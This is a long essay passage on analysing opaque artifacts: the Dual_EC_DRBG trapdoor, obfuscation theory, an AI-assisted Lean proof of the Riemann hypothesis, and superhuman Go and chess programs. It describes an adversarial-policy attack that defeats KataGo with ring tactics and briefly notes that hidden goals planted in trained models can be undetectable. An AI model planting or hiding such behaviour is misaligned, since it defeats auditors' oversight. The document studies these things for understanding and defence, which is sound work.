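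Analysts could see that something was hidden in Gauss. Dual_EC_DRBG was a harder problem because they could not tell whether anything was hidden in it, even though its full specification was public.

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which depended on two fixed constants called P and Q. The standard didn't explain where the constants came from.

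In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, at a cryptography conference. They showed that a secret number connected the two constants, and that anyone who knew it could predict the rest of the generator's output after seeing a small amount. They tested this with their own constants, for which they did know the number.

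Such a number can exist without anyone knowing it. Suppose a simpler standard contains the constants 5 and 8, and its arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 23. The sixth power of 5 is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the secret number is 6. A designer who computed the 8 this way knows the secret number. If the designer picked 8 at random instead, the number is still 6 even though the designer doesn't know it, because every number from 1 to 22 is the remainder of some power of 5. An outsider could find it by trying at most 22 powers. For P and Q, which are points on a curve, the best known methods would need about 2^128 steps to find the number that connects them.

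Shumow and Ferguson had therefore proved that a key to the trapdoor existed, but not that anyone had it. They said they weren't accusing NIST of putting in a back door and didn't know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. More analysis of P and Q wouldn't have shown whether anyone had the key, since an honest designer could have published the same two constants as a dishonest one.

The evidence that someone held the key came from outside the artifact. In September 2013 The New York Times, reporting on classified documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The newspaper didn't publish the memos in full, and nobody has made the secret number public, so the evidence falls somewhat short of proof. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later dropped it from the standard.

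Analysts can sometimes prove with mathematics alone that an artifact could hide something. To show that it does, they need a key, a confession or an example of the hidden behavior. Critics of DES had also seen unexplained numbers and an NSA connection, but their suspicion of a trapdoor seems to have been mistaken.

### What theory says about hiding a program

Computer scientists have studied how well a designer could, in principle, hide how a program works. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but people can't understand it. Ideally, someone who has the rewritten code would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it and looking at the outputs.

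In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs that give themselves away. Imagine one that contains two secret words, "heron" and "quartz". (Real ones would be long random strings.) It follows these rules:

1. If the input is "heron", print "quartz".
2. If the input is another program, run that program on "heron". If the result is "quartz", print both secret words.
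3. For any other input, print nothing.

People who can only send in inputs learn nothing, because they would have to guess a secret word first. But anyone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself. The copy turns "heron" into "quartz", so the program prints both words. No amount of scrambling prevents this, because the scrambled code must still do the same thing. The full proof also handles complications such as input programs that never stop.

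This is less useful to analysts than it sounds. The theorem shows that secrets can't be hidden in some specially built programs, which print them when run on their own code, but most programs don't do this. Some simple programs are easy to hide. For example, a program that checks a password can store just a hash of the password, which is essentially what Gauss did.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs of the same length that always give the same answers, such as one that doubles a number and one that adds the number to itself. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell in any reasonable time which was which. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that meeting this goal hides at least as much as any other method could. Suppose another method turns a program into a version that hides more. Once the original and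 that version are the same length, obfuscating them gives results that nobody can tell apart, so the obfuscated original can't reveal anything the other version would have concealed.

For years nobody knew whether such a method existed. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013, but other cryptographers broke several of the early proposals. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published one whose security follows from long-studied assumptions. These constructions were far too slow for ordinary software, so they are more relevant to what a very capable designer might do than to the malware analysts meet today.

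Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some hidden behavior in trained models is undetectable. The proof doesn't establish how common such behavior is. In tests, auditors have found some goals that other researchers planted in models.

### What hiding costs, and when analysts can refuse

Concealment has drawbacks for designers. Gauss's hidden part could run only on a computer with exactly the right names on it, so it would have failed if the victim had removed a program whose name it needed. The encryption also attracted attention: Kaspersky asked the public for help with the hidden part, which it might not have done if it could have read it.

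A hidden trapdoor can also help someone other than its designer. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG and that in 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's value for the constant Q with another. The trapdoor was already part of the design, so whoever did this could take it over just by changing the constant.

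Analysts who commission or buy an artifact can also refuse what they can't check, as Christiano suggested. They don't need to show that it hides something. In November 2007 the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual_EC_DRBG under any circumstances. Users who followed this advice lost almost nothing, because the same standard contained three other generators, all much faster. A designer who wanted to remove the suspicion could have chosen the constants by a public method, for instance from the digits of pi.

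But the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products, and kept it as the default until September 2013. Many people who depended on the generator had never heard of it and so couldn't refuse it. The operators at Natanz couldn't refuse Stuxnet either, because they didn't know it was there.

Refusal works better when whoever controls access makes it a rule. In October 2018 Google banned obfuscated code from extensions in its Chrome Web Store, and said that more than 70 percent of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained such code. That figure doesn't show how many harmless extensions were also obfuscated, but their developers could comply by submitting readable code. A similar rule for neural networks would exclude all the large ones, because they are hard to read even when nobody has hidden anything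 in them, and their developers have no readable version to submit.

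## A proof that was checked before it was understood

A designer who wants people to trust an artifact can supply evidence that anyone can check. In mathematics, this now works even when nobody has read the artifact. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made public a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had used the company's Claude model to find. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, but no paper explaining the proof. Within a day, other people had confirmed that it was correct, though they didn't yet understand it.

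Alpöge didn't fully understand the proof either. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. The proof is therefore the clearest recent case of people studying work they could not have produced. It is also one of the best documented, because almost everyone involved published dated results.

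### The hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) introduces as a sum. For any number s greater than 1, the function equals 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., continued forever. For s = 2, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same total, so the function carries information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have two coordinates, like points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate, called the real part, is 1/2.

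If the hypothesis is true, the primes can't be too unevenly spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error at a million is at most about 550, and that the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

### What Lean checks

Alpöge's code is a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. To prove on paper that two even numbers always add up to an even number, someone might write that the numbers are 2m and 2n, so their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. In Lean, every step needs a stated reason. To get from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n), the proof has to cite the rule for taking out a common factor, which someone must have already proved in Lean. The reasons eventually lead back to a few axioms, statements that mathematicians accept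 without proof.

A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow exactly from the reason given for it. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose a step, so it doesn't matter whether the designer found the steps by insight, by luck or with an AI system that nobody understands. This is an extreme case of an answer being easier to check than to find.

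The kernel can also check far more material than a person can. Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take a person more than 23 years.

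### Four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them in roughly this form:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
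3. Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely looks like it?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that the proof had passed on all four counts. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they established this.

For the first question, they could rely on earlier work, because Alpöge had proved a statement that was already in Mathlib. Experts in number theory and Lean had written and examined that statement long before anyone had a proof. To answer the second, dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers.

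The third question matters because an author could cheat by defining something else, calling it the zeta function, and proving an easy theorem about it. The theorem would look right to anyone who read only its last line. So the communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

For the fourth, the communities ran the proof through Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. To guard against malicious code, they ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained only data, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

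Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a similar set of checks. An author can also cheat by adding the desired result as an axiom and then proving it in one line, but *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them and found no errors.

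### The lines that people still had to read

A program can check that a proof establishes its statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the right one. For this proof, they had to read about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests those lines by removing one condition at a time and seeing what goes wrong.

In words, Mathlib's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the condition about trivial zeros, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

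The condition that s is not 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum grows without limit, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. The formal version of the hypothesis that David Loeffler first announced didn't exclude 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the arbitrary value had been zero, 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and anyone could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few steps. The value isn't zero, so the early version was correct by luck, but Mathlib now excludes 1 anyway.

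Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions that describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This time he wrote the statements himself, so readers had to examine them more carefully. Two of them would have been false if he had written "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero".

Andrew Sutherland of MIT found another way to guard against a mistranslation. According to Fukui, he used equivalences that others had already formalized to link the result to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic. One of these equivalences, from Jeffrey Lagarias, uses the sum H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + e^H × ln H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and H is about 3.103,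 which gives a limit of about 28.32, just above the sum. A reader who has never seen a complex number can understand this statement, although no amount of testing would prove it for every n.

### How the argument works

Some readers began mapping the proof on the day it came out. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into fourteen components and summarizes them in three steps. First, the proof limits how far a certain sum over primes can rise above its expected value. Second, it shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit. Third, any nontrivial zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there can be none on the left either.

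The first step is the hard one. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) explained it in ordinary mathematical language at the end of November. In a much simplified form, the proof limits how large R, the excess over the expected value, can be. It constructs a family of functions and measures something like their volume in two ways. If one method shows that the volume is at most 100 − R and the other shows that it is at least 90, then R cannot be more than 10.

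To get a tighter limit on R, the proof uses a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with a different symmetry. Each lift subtracts another R from the maximum volume. With 1,000 lifts, the volume is at most 100 − 1,000R, and since a volume can't be negative, R can't be more than 0.1. For a sum over numbers up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, which brings R down to roughly the size that the hypothesis requires.

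Alpöge credits Claude with choosing this length. He says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros, but in the new proof each theta lift serves a similar purpose.

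So within two weeks, mathematicians could describe the strategy quite clearly. Most of the remaining difficulty was in proving the two volume estimates. Liu's paper is about 700 pages long, and its main text takes about 600 pages to prove the limit on R and only about seven to derive the hypothesis from it.

### Shortening it and writing it out

Nobody had tried to make the original code short. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten Lean proof made with Claude. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 as many as the original. At one line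 every ten seconds, a person could read it in about five months of full-time work.

Written explanations appeared just as quickly. By 22 November Rubinstein, working with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, had written a 265-page guide to the proof for the original zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove it, and it lists what remains to be written up. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes two more accounts: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page version by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Claude drafted the 73-page version under Adriazola's direction, and the text identifies the steps that it assumes without proof.

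On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that uses a sum over primes only at fourth powers, such as 1, 16 and 81, but did not derive one of the arithmetic estimates it needs. Rubinstein and Holtz both made it easier to see how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but left at least part of that estimate unproved.

Liu went further and proved the estimate using only results from the existing mathematical literature, without relying on the Lean code. Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and checking. Liu's success suggests that the analysts faced a smaller concept gap than the public cryptographers who studied DES. The proof was enormously long and combined its tools in a surprising way, but experts in each area already knew most of those tools. The analysts also had the designer's cooperation, every step of the argument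 and AI assistants that could work through it with them.

A complete written proof doesn't mean people understand why the theorem is true. On 24 November, before Liu's paper appeared, The Register quoted Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true." Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. According to McBurnett, Alpöge concluded that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that the proof is so difficult because they have set up the problem badly.

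By early December, some experts could at least teach parts of the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

### A readable attempt that failed

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's attempted proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages of ordinary mathematics written without AI. Landymore reports that Masullo had worked on it for more than ten years. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considered it far from ready.

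About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the manuscript. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. By the end of November, McBurnett reports, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may have been slips that Masullo could easily correct. But they also showed that the argument depended on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it had not made the hypothesis any easier to prove.

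A mathematician could follow the reasoning on any page of Masullo's manuscript, but the proof was incomplete. Alpöge's code was correct, though almost unreadable. The episode shows that writing a proof formally helps to expose steps an author has skipped. It doesn't show how much faster the AI agents were than an expert reader, because it isn't clear how many of the problems Conrad had already found.

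Fukui, a psychiatrist with an interest in mathematics, describes how this happened to his own work. He thought he had proved that nobody can fill a 3 × 3 magic square with nine different square numbers. His proof argued that certain numbers could never be squares because the formula for them was not the square of another formula. This doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. He had missed the problem on paper, but in Lean he had to state the missing claim as a separate condition, and then he saw that he had no proof of it.

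### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. An ordinary proof, they argue, gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle work through it themselves. A mathematician who hasn't read Alpöge's code has to trust the checkers.

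This is a fair description of the ideal, but long human proofs had already departed from it. Fukui's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. Its original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Most mathematicians who use the theorem have to trust those authors, whereas they can at least rerun a Lean check themselves.

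De Toffoli and Duede's stronger argument is that mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to solve the next problem, and a certificate of correctness contains no such ideas. Fukui calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt" and argues that methods can spread only through people who understand them.

Later events partly contradict this. On 29 November, nine days after the release, Liu and the company Axiom separately published extensions of the method to wider families of number systems. Axiom's extension still depended on three published theorems that the company had not formalized. Perhaps some people already understood the method well enough to reuse it, or perhaps AI systems can apply a method to a new problem before people fully understand it. In the second case, people's understanding could fall further behind even as the number of theorems grows.

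The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to spend more effort on what he calls digesting proofs. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how far their proofs had been digested, and puts Alpöge's last. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao said that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for explaining results, checking them, and finding the best proof of each. He has also suggested that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

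Tao (2026) worries that an AI solution can spoil a problem. On 3 September he gave the example of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Weather forecasters don't need a theorem about whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. Mathematicians valued the question mainly because they expected to develop new ideas while trying to answer it. If an AI system answers it in a way that teaches them little, they lose much of the reason to work on it.

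But people have sometimes understood an AI proof quickly. In summer 2026 an internal version of Claude proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are on the critical line, using an intricate argument whose main idea was hard to see. By 2 September, Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) had replaced the elaborate matrix calculations with a single inequality, which let him directly apply a known theorem about the spacing of the zeros. Knowing that the result was true and roughly how to reach it probably helped him, as a working specimen helped the engineers who copied the magnetron. This proof was also far smaller than the one in November.

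### Does shorter mean easier to understand?

For his doctorate in the 1980s, Stan Letovsky studied how people understand computer programs. Programmers understand unfamiliar code partly by recognizing patterns they already know. Letovsky wrote a system that looked for known patterns in a program and replaced each with its name, which made the program shorter and easier to follow. For example, someone who knows what sorting is can read "sort the list" instead of twenty lines of instructions. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that people may understand proofs in the same way.

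This method needs a library of known patterns, which the analysts of the alien computer lacked. But Letovsky points out that repetition can also reveal a pattern. If the same fifty lines occur two hundred times, an analyst can define them once and name them, even without knowing what they are for. An AI system that never introduces such definitions will write proofs that are longer and harder to read than necessary.

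Sernau's rewriting partly supports Letovsky, because people found the shorter proof much easier to work with. But Sernau also released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, a quarter of the length of the readable one, and Liu worked from the readable one. Past a certain point, removing lines seems to make a proof harder to follow. Letovsky accepts that things other than size may matter.

A clear explanation of a proof can also get the proof wrong. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier AI proof about the Navier-Stokes equations. OpenAI had released the proof in written and Lean versions, and the paper showed that the two did not correspond. The successful Lean check was therefore no evidence that the written argument was correct. The same caution applies to every guide to Alpöge's proof, because Lean has certified the code but people still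 have to check the explanations.

### What a formal check settles

In terms of the five levels, the analysts verified a stated property in one day and had a partial explanation after two weeks. Verification can come before explanation, which is unusual, because a formal check leaves little to judgment. Once people agree on the statement and the axioms, anyone with a computer can check whether the proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it.

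Few other artifacts come with such an exact statement. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than 160 years, and Mathlib already contained a Lean version of it. People who commission a computer program usually have to write the statement themselves, and they can easily leave something out. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers and requires a formal proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is in order. If the company also required the output to contain the same names as the input, it would still have to rule out a program that takes a century to finish, or one that secretly sends the list to a competitor.

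A more capable designer may find gaps the customer would never think of. Fukui therefore recommends more scrutiny when the author of a proof also chose the statement. Alpöge's main statement was safer because other people had settled it in advance, though even they needed Buzzard and Ellenberg to notice the problem at 1.

A proof about a physical artifact can only apply to a mathematical description of it. Engineers could prove that a bridge in a computer model will carry a certain load, but they would still have to inspect the steel. For many questions about AI systems, such as whether one is honest with its users, nobody has an adequate mathematical description.

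## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go programs are easier to judge than most AI systems because the rules settle who has won. Strength is also easy to measure. In chess, a player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and a player rated 75 points above an opponent should score about 61 percent of the points in their games (1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61). The best programs are so far ahead of the best people that nobody disputes which side is more capable.

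People have studied these programs for years under good conditions: they can play as many games as they like, have the program evaluate any position, and try out its advice at little risk. Top players have picked up useful ideas this way without a full explanation of them. But for years, Go players failed to notice that some of their strongest programs had a major weakness.

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, and KataGo, a free Go program, both learned by playing against themselves. Each has a neural network that suggests moves for a given position and estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, the program searches ahead by trying sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines for each move.

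The search shows which move the program rates highest, but not what makes the resulting positions good. Language models don't yet explain this well. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight of them and found that their explanations often relied on superficial observations. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that most people can't follow long sequences of engine moves, so these don't help ordinary players much either.

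### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to take new chess ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to people. They released a first version in 2023.

The researchers started with positions where AlphaZero's search had found a good line of play and a worse one, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. Suppose a tiny network has three internal numbers. Along the good line they are 4, 1, 6 and then 5, 2, 7. Along the worse line they are 2, 1, 6 and then 3, 2, 8. Only the first number is higher on the good line at both steps, so "the first number is high" is a candidate concept. A real layer can have more than 16,000 numbers, so the researchers looked for a weighted sum that used only a few.

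Most candidates were useless or already familiar. To favor ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether an earlier version, which rarely found the right moves for a concept, could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Finally, they dropped concepts that the network's activity on human games explained as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games did. That removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

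Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, usually four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
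|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it farther forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a turn. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

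The result is encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder check is less reassuring. If the lesson had no effect, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would still rise about 5 percent of the time, as often as ten coin tosses give eight or more heads.

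The study also describes no control group of players, although the researchers did compare the earlier version of AlphaZero they taught with a copy trained on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves.

Even a large, controlled study of this kind wouldn't show that the players understood the reason for AlphaZero's moves. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, and the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what two of the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common. In the dialogue about the alien computer, Red set the higher standard of being able to adapt an idea and explain it. The grandmasters made some progress on adapting AlphaZero's ideas, but nobody has written an explanation of them.

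Deeper parts of a chess network may also be harder to describe in human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers.

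### How Go players changed

There is much more evidence about Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs became freely available the following year.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo estimates a 52 percent chance of winning with its own choice and 49 percent with the professional's, the professional's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The quality of play was fairly flat for the first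 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier.

The timing suggests that people needed access to a program, not just records of its games. According to a review, *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while Go players in the Korean Army, who couldn't use them, did not. The soldiers may also have had less time to practice, but this comparison is better evidence that access caused the improvement than the dates alone.

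Shin and colleagues give good reasons to think that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players could still have memorized patterns for one corner of the board, which recur in games that are new as a whole. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that the gains were largest early in the game, when memorized patterns help most.

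The style of play changed less than its quality improved. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge advanced while the diversity of play fell.

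Professionals also now leave more of the board unsettled. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly unresolved areas of the board depend on each other. This "tension" in professional games rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and remains close to the level in games between strong programs. But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI can't easily account for all of it. Human players also make mistakes more often as fights accumulate, which suggests that they have adopted a more complicated style without fully mastering it.

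### A weakness in KataGo

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to analyze their games. In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) reported a way to beat it almost every time.

The researchers found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to win games against a fixed copy of KataGo, not by reading the network. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its preferred moves in any position but had no access to the network's weights. It first learned to make KataGo end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked this method and trained the adversary again, and it found a much more serious flaw.

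The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before it loses the whole ring, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

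A person can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the trick to beat four other strong Go programs.

Wang and colleagues found the flaw first and only then looked inside the network for its source. They compared how the network processed two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The clearest differences were in a few parts of one layer, so they knew where to look but still had no explanation for the flaw.

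KataGo's main developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. That soon stopped the original adversary, but further training produced new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other repairs. In each case a new adversary won often by attacking a ring:

| Repair | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move for the repaired program |
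|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

With the last repair, Tseng and colleagues tested an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, so it may judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. They trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant points. It had the same weakness, so the original design can't be the whole cause. They suspect that playing only against itself exposes a program to too little variety, but nobody has established this.

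The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 percent of games when the repaired program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Defending against a known attack took little compute, but each defense failed to generalize, even to variations that people find easy to handle. In this one respect, people have a concept that KataGo lacks, since amateurs readily learn to recognize a dangerous ring.

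### Why nobody noticed

KataGo's users had nearly ideal access to it, because its code and networks are public and nobody was hiding anything. Yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their work.

Most people who study with a Go program want to find good moves. Following its advice leads them into positions like those in its training, where the advice is excellent. The ring attack requires play so poor that the adversary loses to amateurs, and someone trying to improve has little reason to play that way. KataGo's results against strong opponents didn't reveal this weakness either. KataGo beats professionals but loses to the adversary, so no single scale of strength can rank all these players.

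A professional can try a program's idea in a few games and drop it if it fails, so a full explanation isn't essential. But this testing doesn't reveal faults in positions the professional never tries, and it can leave people relying on a flawed program to judge moves. Shin and colleagues, for example, used KataGo to grade human moves. KataGo's grades would be unreliable in positions with dangerous rings, but this probably did little harm because such rings should be rare in professional games.

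Once the adversary had exposed the trick, people could easily teach novices to defend against it. This supports Christiano's claim that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding one. But someone still had to find the flaw, and training the adversary that found it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

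## What people have recovered from trained networks

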